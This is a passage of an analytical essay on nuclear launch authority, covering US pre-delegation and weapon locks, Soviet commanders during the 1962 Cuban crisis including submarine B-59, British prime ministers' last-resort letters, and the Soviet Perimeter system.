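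| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Unnecessary if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States that has already happened | Every effort required | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort that would not endanger the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

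Commanders had the most freedom where the weapons would explode far from civilians. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was much less serious if they hit only military forces. The belief is reasonable about the immediate damage, but it leaves out escalation. A nuclear weapon that sinks a submarine may kill no civilians and still convince the other side that a nuclear war has begun.

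Bundy wrote his summary during an election campaign. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, had spoken publicly about advance authority, and Johnson had denied that there was any. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

Johnson's advisers later objected mainly that the instructions gave commanders too little choice. The 1959 text referred to the enemy responsible for the attack, but by 1964 the authorised retaliation covered the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc. General Andrew Goodpaster, director of the Joint Staff, explained that this meant every communist country in the bloc except Yugoslavia. The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018) points out that the main war plan already let the president spare China, an option not open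 to a commander acting in his place.

On 14 October 1968 Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford recommended that President Johnson change the commanders' nuclear orders, which had been in force for at least four and a half years. According to the White House's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was small or accidental. Under the new orders commanders could respond on a limited scale, against one country or the other, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the change the next day.

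A government that fears an officer's discretion will give him a simple rule, and if the rule is wrong for the actual emergency, he has no authority to depart from it. The 1968 revision gave commanders more discretion in order to make a catastrophe less likely.

Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, reports that the new instructions also set out how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if he was unavailable, for the four commands with the largest nuclear responsibilities. Eisenhower had wanted few people to hold this authority, but a handful of officers could all be killed in the same attack as the president.

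### Locks, and the submarines without them

Kennedy and Johnson kept pre-delegation, but they also began to take away lower-ranking people's ability to fire nuclear weapons. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a March 1963 directive that gave the project the highest national priority and an August 1963 directive on a lock for the Minuteman, a land-based intercontinental missile. Over the following years, locks spread to other land-based missiles and to bombers.

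Locks are compatible with pre-delegation if senior commanders hold the codes. The locks then prevent pilots and missile crews from using the weapons without their commander's approval, but they do not prevent the commander from misjudging an attack.

Before the locks, control over those lower ranks depended largely on discipline. Daniel Ellsberg, who visited Pacific bases for the government before he became known for the Pentagon Papers, said in 1977 that he had met a major at Kunsan, South Korea, in 1960 who had twelve aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. According to the newspaper report *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, the major "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China. This is one man's account of a conversation 17 years earlier, and no released document gives a major such authority. But the major was able to order an attack, and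 apparently believed he would have the right to do so in an emergency.

The navy's ballistic missile submarines remained an exception for more than three decades. Their crews needed an authenticated order before they were allowed to fire, but they could physically fire without a code from outside. Submerged submarines are hard to reach, and the navy feared that a missing code would disable the force most likely to survive a surprise attack. A launch required several people aboard to cooperate, so the captain could not fire alone. The Pentagon decided in its 1994 review of nuclear policy to fit the submarines with coded control devices by 1997, though British submarines still have none.

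No American crew ever launched without authority, and by 1997 the submarines had made more than 3,000 patrols. For a disaster of this size, that record is not strong evidence that procedures and training are enough. If the true risk had been one unauthorised launch in every thousand patrols, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000. The record rules out a high risk, but the remaining risk could still be greater than any government would knowingly accept.

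### Whether pre-delegation was worth its risks

Pre-delegation made retaliation more certain if an attack destroyed Washington. Without it, officers with working bombers and missiles would have had to find a surviving successor to the president or act illegally. At a meeting in March 1964, Johnson and his advisers assumed that if the president and vice president were unavailable, power would pass to McNamara, although the Speaker of the House was next in the legal line of succession. Officials who made this mistake in peacetime would probably not have identified the right successor after a nuclear attack.

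It is much less clear that pre-delegation deterred anyone, because successive governments kept it secret. Deterrence is the benefit that could best justify the policy, but it is also the one with the least evidence. Soviet leaders could have read both Goldwater's remarks and Johnson's denial. They may have assumed that some such arrangement existed, in which case announcing it would have added little deterrence.

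The main risk was that a commander would meet the conditions by mistake. Around 1960, Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day. Because this happened so often, requiring a loss of contact offered little protection. The remaining safeguard on those days was his judgment of whether an attack was under way. Nobody is known to have come close to using the authority wrongly, but the most important test, a loss of contact combined with convincing signs of attack, may never have occurred.

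Eisenhower accepted the risk partly because he believed that Soviet leaders would not make decisions that destroyed their own country, and partly because he trusted his commanders. If he was right about Soviet leaders, a surprise attack was very unlikely and nearly every alarm would be false. Delegation is hardest to justify in those conditions, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Delegating authority for air defence was easier to justify, because a late decision would have let through bombs that an early one might have stopped, while retaliation after the bombs had landed could save far fewer people.

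### The president's sole authority

If commanders lost their authority to use nuclear weapons, only the president could wrongly order their use. The president has had sole authority over nuclear use as a matter of policy since 1948, and in practice since August 1945, when Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his approval. The defence secretary advises the president but has no veto. Wellerstein cites former defence secretary William Perry, who confirmed that a determined president could bypass the secretary.

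Wellerstein is not reassured by the common claim that officers would refuse an obviously insane order. Witnesses at a Senate hearing in November 2017 discussed whether the head of Strategic Command might do so, but to Wellerstein the military seemed to treat the matter narrowly, as a question of whether an order was lawful, and to have no formal procedure for a president who insisted. He also thinks the insane president is the wrong example. A president encouraged by aggressive advisers might respond to a crisis with a terrible but coherent decision, which officers would have much less reason to disobey.

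Defenders of sole authority argue that a decision may have to be made within minutes, and that an enemy could paralyse a system that requires two approvers by killing one of them. Both arguments are strong when missiles are already on their way, but weak when the president is considering using nuclear weapons first, with no attack in progress, because taking an hour to get a second person's agreement would then usually do little harm. A veto over first use could therefore prevent some wrongful actions without slowing retaliation, though first use would still be hard to define when the president believes that an attack is imminent.

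Perry and Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, go further and have argued that the United States should be confident enough in its surviving forces to absorb a first strike before retaliating. The president would then not have to decide within minutes, but Eisenhower's problem would return, because the president might not survive the strike. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that a president in Washington during an attack could either command the forces until he died or try to escape, "but not both" (quoted in the blog *our greatest blessings come to us by way of madness*, 2012).

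The alternative is to launch while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. The following year William Odom, a White House military adviser, argued against this because he did not trust the warning systems, the National Security Archive reports. A faulty sensor can mislead a president who launches on warning, much as a dead telephone line can mislead a commander with pre-delegated authority.

### What is publicly known today

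The documentary record of pre-delegation is good up to 1968 and very thin afterwards. Johnson's staff passed the Furtherance papers to Richard Nixon's, but the released files do not show whether Nixon kept the policy. Ellsberg said in 1977 that he had heard Nixon renewed it with some changes. Blair concluded from his own research that pre-delegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. When the first Eisenhower documents came out in 1998, a White House official refused to comment, but *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, cited unnamed sources who said parts of the policy still existed. Their statements are weak evidence and are now almost thirty years old.

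Plans for keeping the government running may have replaced the delegation of nuclear authority to officers. These plans aim to ensure that a legal successor to the president survives, so that officers need no authority of their own. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) describes a Strategic Command email from December 2017 that bases nuclear authority on the laws about who may exercise the president's powers. The email fits this view, but it is weak evidence because an email about succession would not necessarily mention a secret delegation.

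Better communications may also have reduced the need for pre-delegation. General John Hyten told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear force in 27 months as head of Strategic Command, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. This is a great improvement on Felt's daily failures, but those months were peaceful, and pre-delegation is meant for when an enemy is trying to destroy the network.

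Public accounts of how a launch decision would work still centre on the president. According to an explainer from The Republic of Agora (2025), the president would hear a briefing on the likely military, diplomatic and legal consequences. He or she would probably consult the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the relevant commanders, and perhaps allies, but the president makes the decision. Whether any commander could now order a launch if the president were dead or out of reach remains secret.

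## Soviet commanders in and around Cuba in 1962

No American commander is known to have faced the emergency that Eisenhower's instructions covered. Soviet officers came closer in October 1962. That summer Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had begun secretly shipping nuclear missiles and tens of thousands of troops to Cuba. President Kennedy announced on 22 October that he had discovered the missiles and would blockade the island. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles.

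During those six days, officers far from Moscow had the means to use nuclear weapons against an invasion, fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and shoot down an American reconnaissance plane, but they fired only at the plane.

### Pliyev and the tactical nuclear weapons

General Issa Pliyev, an old friend of both Khrushchev and the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, commanded the Soviet forces on the island. As far as historians know, he needed codes from Moscow to launch the missiles that threatened American cities. But he also had 98 tactical warheads for use against an invading force. The National Security Archive (2013) lists 80 for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and 6 bombs for Il-28 aircraft.

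These weapons had no locks. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, finds that only procedure prevented Pliyev from using them. The warheads were stored apart from the missiles, and he would have needed the cooperation of men all along the chain of command. One of them, Nikolai Beloborodov, who ran the storage site, later said that nobody could have used a warhead until his officers had received special codes. If the weapons really had no locks, those codes can only have proved that an order was genuine, and they would have stopped Pliyev only if Beloborodov insisted on them.

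Pliyev's authority to act is harder to establish than his ability to do so. His main orders, dated 8 September, survive in signed form. Malinovsky and Zakharov (1962), in *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba*, told him that the Soviet government would decide whether his forces went into combat. His forces were to fire the long-range missiles only on a signal from Moscow, and the cruise missiles aimed at the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay only on a signal from the General Staff.

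Malinovsky never signed a second order of the same date, which would have let Pliyev use the tactical weapons against an American attack if he could not reach Moscow. According to Kramer, all other means of defence also had to have proved insufficient. The order was much like the pre-delegation Eisenhower had approved.

General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, presented the draft at a conference in Havana in 1992. He said that Malinovsky had given commanders the same permission orally before they left for Cuba, and other Soviet veterans agreed. The National Security Archive finds this plausible and suspects that Malinovsky wanted the arrangement but Khrushchev had not approved it. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris 2012) states that Moscow did delegate the authority and that Khrushchev withdrew it after Kennedy's speech of 22 October, but acknowledges that historians disagree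 about whether Khrushchev ever granted it.

Kramer denies that Pliyev had the authority at any time during the crisis. In Kramer's reading, Malinovsky considered pre-delegating it in late summer but decided not to.

Both sides cite the telegrams that Malinovsky sent during the crisis. On 22 October he ordered Pliyev to prepare to repel a landing with all his forces except the missile division and Beloborodov's warheads. On 26 October Pliyev sent a cable whose text has not come to light. Kramer infers from Moscow's reply that Pliyev reported Castro's wish to prepare for a nuclear strike and asked for approval to move warheads closer to the missiles. The Soviet leadership refused. On 27 October Malinovsky "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev must not use nuclear weapons "without orders from Moscow" (*Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV*, 1962). The ban covered missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas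 and aircraft.

The National Security Archive sees this telegram as indirect support for Gribkov, since it suggests that Moscow feared its commanders believed they could fire. That inference seems weak, because Malinovsky was confirming an existing ban in answer to a request from Pliyev, and the request is enough to explain the telegram. He may have imposed the ban on 22 October to cancel an oral permission, as Gribkov's account implies, or there may have been no such permission.

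On either reading, Pliyev had no authority to use nuclear weapons once the order of 22 October reached him. The first warheads had arrived on 4 October, so the disagreement concerns only the roughly 18 days when an oral permission could have applied to weapons actually in Cuba.

The evidence for that oral permission is an unsigned draft and what veterans remembered thirty years later. Gribkov was not always a reliable witness. In 1994 he claimed that Pliyev had ordered warheads out of storage on 26 October without authorization, but he offered no evidence and later told Kramer that he could not be certain. Beloborodov insisted that no warhead had left storage, and Pliyev's deputy Leonid Garbuz supported him. Several officers vouched for the oral permission, and it may have been given, but it has not been established.

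An invasion would have tested the ban severely. At about 4 p.m. on 27 October, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended an air strike for the 29th and an invasion a week later. Malinovsky's telegram that day made no exception for lost contact, so Pliyev would have had no right to fire even if American bombs had cut him off from Moscow and his troops were being overrun.

Pliyev might have used nuclear weapons despite Moscow's ban. Kramer thinks that Khrushchev did not intend to order their use, whatever happened to Cuba. But Pliyev and his officers on the island would have been fighting for their lives. Kramer takes the request of 26 October as a sign that Pliyev was willing to use tactical weapons if necessary, and McNamara later concluded that the invaders would almost surely have faced nuclear attack. Nobody can know what Pliyev would have done, but Moscow could not have enforced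 its ban once the bombing started.

### The U-2

On the morning of 27 October a Soviet missile destroyed an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. General Stepan Grechko, Pliyev's deputy for air defence, had authorised the shot. McNamara, relying on Gribkov and other witnesses, gives this account in Arms Control Today's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) and adds that Grechko acted at the Cubans' urging and against Khrushchev's orders. Grechko reportedly tried to reach Pliyev first but could not.

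Grechko's orders were not entirely consistent. The September order told the air-defence forces to keep foreign aircraft out of Cuban airspace, which seems to permit shooting at intruders. But Malinovsky and Zakharov had also said that only Pliyev could decide to bring those forces into action. According to Kramer, the rules of engagement allowed Soviet troops to shoot down American planes only if they were attacking. A plane taking photographs was not attacking, although an officer who expected an invasion within days might have thought the difference unimportant.

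Moscow had delegated this decision to Pliyev, so in principle nobody needed to call the Kremlin. But this helped only while Pliyev could be reached. When he couldn't, Grechko faced the choice that pre-delegation is supposed to settle, whether to wait for approval or act without it, one level down the chain of command. The September order did not give him Pliyev's authority in Pliyev's absence.

Waiting would also have done little harm. Shooting down the plane risked a war, while letting it go would have given the Americans more photographs of an island they had been photographing for two weeks.

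Nobody in Moscow was sure what had happened, and Khrushchev and most of his colleagues wrongly believed that Castro had ordered Soviet troops to fire. Malinovsky sent Khrushchev a report on the incident, which the Russian defence ministry declassified in May 2022 along with other files that the Wilson Center has published in English. Officials in Washington took the shot for a deliberate escalation by the Soviet government, as Khrushchev had expected. The sociologist Andreas Glaeser describes this as a general feature of the crisis, in which both leaders had trouble controlling their own forces but each believed that the other remained in control of his.

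The Joint Chiefs recommended their air strike that afternoon, but the shootdown was probably not the main reason, because most of Kennedy's advisers had favoured an attack when they first met on 16 October. Kennedy did not retaliate. Anderson's death was irreversible, but whether war followed still depended on Kennedy, who had time to think.

The incident may have helped to end the crisis by frightening leaders. Kramer writes that everyone in Moscow was certain that more such incidents could put events beyond their control, and Norris thinks fear of unintended escalation was a key reason for the settlement, especially on the Soviet side. That hardly supports Grechko's decision, which turned out well only because two governments chose not to respond as he had.

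### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had left the Kola Peninsula in northern Russia on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The original plan put them under Pliyev's command once they reached Cuba, but they never got there. Malinovsky's telegram of 27 October went to Pliyev and did not mention torpedoes, so it did not restrain the submarine captains.

The captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine, above or below the waterline, according to the National Security Archive (2012). This was a fairly good condition, because a captain can tell whether his hull has a hole more easily than whether a war has begun. But because the instructions were oral, a captain had no text to check when he was frightened and exhausted, and historians have little to go on beyond what the captains remembered.

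The submarine crews were exhausted. Their boats were not built for tropical waters, and one submariner's diary describes broken equipment, extreme heat, little fresh water, and men who had lost 30–40% of their weight. While the boats stayed deep, their captains might also have no way to learn whether fighting had started.

The American navy did not know about the submarines' nuclear torpedoes. On 24 October it issued a procedure for forcing the submarines to the surface. A ship would drop four or five harmless explosive charges, and any submarine that heard them was to surface heading east. The State Department sent this procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the captains said in later interviews that it never reached them. John Peterson, an American officer who took part in the hunt for B-59, acknowledged in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the sailors underneath.

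On 27 October American destroyers tracked B-59 and dropped practice depth charges. That night the submarine came up with exhausted batteries. American deck logs confirm this much, but what its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did next depends on recollections that the witnesses made public more than thirty years later:

| Witness | Where he was | What he described |
|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov, head of radio interception | On B-59, but not on the conning tower | Savitsky ordered the crew to assemble the nuclear torpedo |
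| Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff | On the conning tower with Savitsky | American planes and searchlights blinded Savitsky, who could have ordered an emergency dive |
| Ryurik Ketov, captain of B-4 | On another submarine | Savitsky ordered a dive and the preparation of the nuclear torpedo, and Arkhipov called him back |
| Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer | On B-59, but not on the conning tower | He relayed Savitsky's order to prepare for firing |

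Savitsky had died before the story became public. The National Security Archive has published Arkhipov's only known public statement about the incident, which he made at a Moscow conference in 1997. Arkhipov said that aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and fired more than 300 shells past the submarine, while destroyers cut across its path. According to Arkhipov, Savitsky could not understand what was happening and might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, after which nobody aboard would have asked whether the planes had been firing at the submarine or beside it. Arkhipov used the word "nuclear" only when he quoted a newspaper headline, and he did not mention his own role.

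Ketov supplied that part in a 2012 interview. In his version, Savitsky thought war had begun, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down. Ketov was on a different submarine and must have heard this from others. He also said the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, whereas Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes Leonenko passing it on.

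In the popular version, as told in The National Interest's *Exposed*, the approval of two officers would normally have been enough to launch the torpedo, but Arkhipov happened to be aboard and was entitled to a say. *Exposed* adds that, in some accounts, he argued at length with Savitsky before the submarine surfaced. This version places the danger under water, during the depth-charging, while Arkhipov and Ketov place it afterwards, on the surface.

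The account of what happened under water comes mainly from Orlov. The journalist Alexander Mozgovoy used Orlov's recollections in a 1995 article and published them in a 2002 book. The National Security Archive calls Orlov's description of the order to assemble the torpedo controversial. Other crew members also say that Savitsky gave some such order, but the evidence for a long argument below deck, or for a formal veto by Arkhipov, is much weaker. Ketov describes no vote, only a senior colleague who had kept watching the Americans.

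The mission report that the brigade's commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention an incident on B-59. The omission is poor evidence that nothing happened, since the commanders tried to keep the story quiet for almost forty years and Arkhipov probably wrote the draft. Savitsky probably did order his crew to prepare the torpedo, for a few minutes at most, because he believed he was under attack. The submarine's hull was intact, so the condition in his oral instructions had not been met.

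If Ketov is right, a blocked stairway and a calm colleague prevented the launch, and nobody had designed either as a safeguard. Two other submarines, B-36 and B-130, were in the same position as B-59, harried by American forces and forced to surface. Each captain who could fire on his own judgment added to the risk of a mistaken launch, a risk the Americans did not know they were taking.

### Weapons the Americans had not found

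American intelligence detected no nuclear warheads in Cuba during the crisis. Analysts mistook the nuclear cruise missiles for a conventional coastal-defence weapon. They photographed a Luna launcher on 25 October and knew it could carry a nuclear warhead, but discounted the possibility that it had one. McNamara learned about the tactical weapons at the Havana conference in 1992, and about the danger from the submarines only in 2001.

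Ten years after that conference, McNamara asked in Arms Control Today what the tactical weapons had been for. If they were meant to deter an invasion, he wrote, how could they have done so when Washington did not know they were there? Any permission Pliyev had to use them was also secret, so it could not have deterred anyone either. If the United States had invaded, as the Joint Chiefs wanted, American troops would have landed within range of nuclear weapons that their commanders had concluded were not there.

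Khrushchev and Malinovsky could tighten Pliyev's orders during the crisis because their cables still reached him, but the new orders did not reduce his ability to fire.

Soviet leaders could take away that ability only by removing the warheads, and at first they did not intend to. Around 5 November Malinovsky told Pliyev that the tactical weapons would probably stay in Cuba under Pliyev's control, and the Soviet government considered eventually handing them over to the Cubans. Khrushchev had sent Anastas Mikoyan to Havana, and after several days of arguing with Castro, Mikoyan decided this was too dangerous. He told Castro that an unpublished Soviet law forbade such transfers, though he had most likely invented it. The last warheads left on 1 December.

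Kramer argues that the crisis strengthened Soviet leaders' determination to keep nuclear decisions in Moscow and to fit their weapons with technical safeguards against unauthorised use. He calls his conclusions tentative because the most important documents are still in Russian archives, but Soviet practice in Eastern Europe is consistent with his argument. In the 1960s the Soviet Union stored nuclear warheads in several allied countries, including some warheads for missiles that belonged to the allies' armies. Soviet troops guarded the bunkers, and no officer of the host country could enter.

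## Retaliation after the leadership is lost: British letters and the Soviet Perimeter system

Soviet leaders wanted to keep nuclear decisions in Moscow, but an enemy could destroy Moscow before they gave an order. British governments have had the same problem in a much smaller country, so each prime minister leaves sealed orders for the commanders of the missile submarines. Soviet engineers instead built Perimeter, a system that could detect a nuclear attack and pass a launch order from a bunker to missiles across the country.

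### When a British commander may open the letter

Every new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each of Britain's ballistic missile submarines. According to Forces News, each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe. Gower (2019), a retired admiral who once oversaw the British command system, explains in *United Kingdom* that only the prime minister can order a launch, but may name deputies in a crisis who take over if he or she dies. Plans from the 1980s also allowed for groups of ministers and officials to leave London before an attack, so that one group could take over as the government. The letters are for a strike that kills all of these people or cuts them off from the submarines.

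The clearest public description of the next steps comes from a brief that officials prepared in 1983 for a possible new prime minister. Thin Pinstriped Line's *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), a blog post on British nuclear planning, quotes it at length. At that time, a commander carried Polaris missiles, the predecessors of today's Trident, and two sealed envelopes. He was to open the first if there were signs of a nuclear attack on Britain, or if all naval broadcasts had been silent for four hours. It contained instructions from the commander-in-chief of the fleet on when to open the second, which held the prime minister's orders. Four hours of silence therefore did not entitle him to read those orders or to fire.

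Gower describes the current process as long and exhaustive, with many stages, but gives no details. The historian Peter Hennessy has written that one of the last tests is to check over several days whether *Today*, the BBC's morning radio news programme, has gone off the air. Arms Control Wonk's *MAD nukes and Englishmen* (2007) quotes the passage. The commander has to rely on listening because sending a radio message could reveal the submarine's position to an enemy.

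The *Today* test is a sensible check because the navy and the BBC are unlikely to break down at the same time. If both are silent for days, the commander has much better evidence of a catastrophe than if only the navy is silent.

A submarine has time for these checks because it is hard to find. British bombers were more vulnerable. According to the 1983 brief, the head of RAF Strike Command could order retaliation on his own responsibility if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could not reach the political authorities. His aircraft had to take off to survive and would soon run out of fuel. The brief said that the fleet commander did not need the same authority because the submarines were invulnerable. Officials thus delegated the decision only where waiting would have destroyed the ability to act, which is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on the value of waiting.

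The recent loss of a communications link may have made naval silence harder to interpret. Campbell (2026), in *Key UK Nuclear Deterrent Link Destroyed Over Yorkshire*, reports that Britain's only emergency link for sending retaliation orders to its submarines, a 1,500-metre aerial hanging from a tethered balloon, broke up in the air during a trial on 4 September. The Ministry of Defence would not say whether weather or sabotage was to blame. This is one journalist's report, and losing the emergency link does not mean that the ordinary ones have failed. But with fewer backups, a submarine is more likely to lose contact with a government that still exists.

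### What the letter can order

Hennessy got his list of options from someone he called a "veteran nuclear planner". The prime minister can tell the commander to put himself under American command, sail to Australia, destroy the attacker's capital, or use his own judgment. The first two apply only if the United States or Australia is "still there". Forces News also lists four options, but combines the American and Australian ones and adds an order not to retaliate.

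Neither list is official. Pashby asked the Ministry of Defence in July 2026 for documents on the options, and *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (2026) reports that the ministry replied that it had none and that the Cabinet Office administers the letters. Old letters are not kept once new ones replace them, so historians cannot compare the lists with what prime ministers wrote. Andy Burnham was then about to replace Keir Starmer, and Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) called writing the letters one of a new prime minister's least known but most important tasks.

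The four options give the commander very different amounts of discretion. If the prime minister has ordered retaliation, the commander judges only whether the conditions for opening the letter have been met and, if necessary, who attacked. Identifying the attacker could be difficult for a commander who has received no messages. If the prime minister has told him to use his own judgment, he decides everything, including whether retaliation would still serve any purpose.

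This last option is hard to reconcile with the usual account of who is responsible. *Hand on the button sub chiefs ‘not legally responsible’ for nuclear attack* (Democrat Online, 2020) quotes Gower as arguing that the legal burden of a launch falls on the prime minister, who would act "only in full possession of the facts", whereas a commander receives none of the information needed to judge whether a strike is lawful. But a prime minister who writes a letter years before an attack has no facts about it. If he or she leaves the choice to the commander, the decision passes to someone who, by Gower's account, cannot judge whether it is lawful.

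### Submarines that need no code from shore

British submarines have no permissive action links, which are locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from being used without a code. Gower attributes this to the last-resort policy, which could not work if the code stayed on shore. The navy could put the code in the safe with the letter, but then anyone who could open the safe could also unlock the weapons.

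The BBC drew attention to the missing locks in 2007. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) reports that the ministry called such locks "not relevant" because a launch requires key members of a crew of about 150 to work together, and they would have to be satisfied that the prime minister had given the order. This protects well against a captain who has gone mad, but less well against a mistake shared by everyone aboard, since they all depend on the same radio receivers to learn whether Britain still exists.

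Officers can also refuse to fire, because a launch requires the crew's cooperation. Robert Forsyth, a former second-in-command in the Polaris force, wrote in a reply to Gower's paper that he and his captain had agreed not to fire without positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower called this insubordination and said it had left a hole in British and NATO security. The private agreement protected against a wrongful first strike, but it could have blocked a genuine order if no news of an attack had reached the submarine. James Acton, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk article, had heard senior naval figures suggest that a commander might use his own judgment even if the letter told him to retaliate.

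An enemy cannot count on either kind of restraint. The government formally made the last-resort arrangements public in 2008, but the contents of each letter remain secret. The enemy in the earlier example attacks only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is below 10%. Suppose he thinks there is a 25% chance that the prime minister has ordered retaliation, and a 90% chance that the submarine will survive and carry out such an order. He would then put the chance of retaliation at 22.5%, which is more than enough to deter him.

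The British letters can deter an attack even if the prime minister has secretly decided against retaliation. According to The American Prospect, Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, told the BBC's *The Human Button* that he would not have ordered retaliation even if a Soviet attack had destroyed Britain. His reluctance would have weakened deterrence only if Soviet leaders had known of it.

### How Perimeter was meant to work

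Perimeter entered service in 1985. One of the most detailed accounts comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it and who described it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for a 2009 article in *Wired*:

1. In a crisis, a senior official would switch the system on. In peacetime it was mostly dormant.
2. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as ground shocks, flashes of light, radiation and changes in air pressure.
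3. If they found any, the system would check its links to the General Staff. If the links still worked and there were no further signs of attack for between 15 minutes and an hour, it would shut down, because someone with the authority to order retaliation was presumably still alive.
4. If the links were dead, the authority to launch would pass to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
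5. If the officers decided to go ahead, they would launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew over the country, they would send launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that there were three duty officers and that the rockets would have climbed about thirty miles. The missiles could then have left their silos even if their crews were dead.

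The first step resembles Eisenhower's pre-delegation, but his commanders had to judge for themselves whether an attack had happened and whether they had really lost contact with the president. Perimeter would have used sensors and communications links to determine both for the officers in the bunker. This protected against a frightened officer who took silence for proof of an attack, but it made the officers dependent on instruments that nobody could test in a real nuclear war.

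### The argument over how automatic it was

Bruce Blair, who brought Perimeter to public attention in 1993, described a doomsday machine in which people played only a small part. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the Soviet missile forces, told American interviewers that the system would launch automatically. But Viktor Surikov, who had worked on Soviet missile design, told the same interview project that the General Staff had rejected a fully automatic version.

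David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) supports Surikov, reporting that Soviet leaders considered leaving retaliation to a computer but chose a system that kept duty officers in the bunker. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, also rejects the idea that Perimeter is an automatic doomsday machine and regards it as mainly a backup way of sending orders. General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, similarly said in 2011 that Perimeter's rockets could deliver a launch order if there was no other way to reach some of the launchers.

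Other descriptions do not mention the officers. RAND, an American research organisation, calls the Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. This is compatible with Hoffman's account, because duty officers in a bunker are not national leaders. The Moscow Times (2020) refers to reports of a system that would trigger missile launches automatically.

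Hoffman's version seems the most likely, since it explains why some insiders remembered an automatic system and others remembered the General Staff rejecting one. It doesn't settle how much the officers could decide. If they had orders to fire whenever the instruments showed that every condition had been met, they would have been carrying out a decision their leaders had already made, but if they were free to refuse, three people in a bunker would have made the final decision on whether the Soviet Union retaliated.

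Even less is known about the system today. Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the Russian missile forces, said in a 2018 interview that it had been modernised, according to a translation in Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*. The changes could have been new rockets and radios, or a reduction in the number of people involved.

### Whether it makes war less likely

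Yarynich thought Perimeter made the Soviet Union safer. Without it, a leader who received a warning of incoming missiles might have had only minutes to fire before he and his command posts were destroyed. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, counts false alarms and misread warnings among the serious dangers of keeping missiles ready to fire. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait to see whether the missiles were real, because somebody would retaliate even if he was dead. On this view, the system helped most by calming Soviet leaders, who knew about it, so it did not matter that the Americans had never heard of it.

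This argument is plausible, but it addresses only part of the pressure to fire early. Perimeter could ensure that a launch order was sent after the leadership was lost, but it could not protect missiles in their silos. Leaders who feared losing most of their missiles still had a reason to launch before the enemy's warheads landed. No public record shows a Soviet leader deciding to wait because Perimeter was available, so its calming effect is a theory about how leaders would have behaved.

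Critics reply that Perimeter adds another way for a war to start by accident. RAND examined three paths to an inadvertent nuclear war: a false alarm from early-warning systems, the escalation of a conventional conflict near Russia, and a false indication from Perimeter itself. According to Yarynich, the third path requires several failures at once. If the sensors wrongly reported a nuclear attack in one crisis in 1,000, and the links to the General Staff failed in one in 50, both would happen in one crisis in 50,000, assuming the failures were independent.

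But if a terrorist attack or an accident caused a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, the sensors would correctly detect it, and the blast might also cut the links. The duty officers would have to judge from a bunker whether the explosion meant war. This is the strongest reason for having people there, though they might have little information beyond their instrument readings.

The other objection is that Perimeter, like secret delegation, could not deter an enemy who had never heard of it. The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* satirized this problem with a secret doomsday machine. Perimeter, also called the Dead Hand, is now publicly known. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, publicly reminded President Donald Trump of it, and Trump announced the next day that he was moving two nuclear submarines. The exchange provides no evidence that publicizing the system reduces tension.

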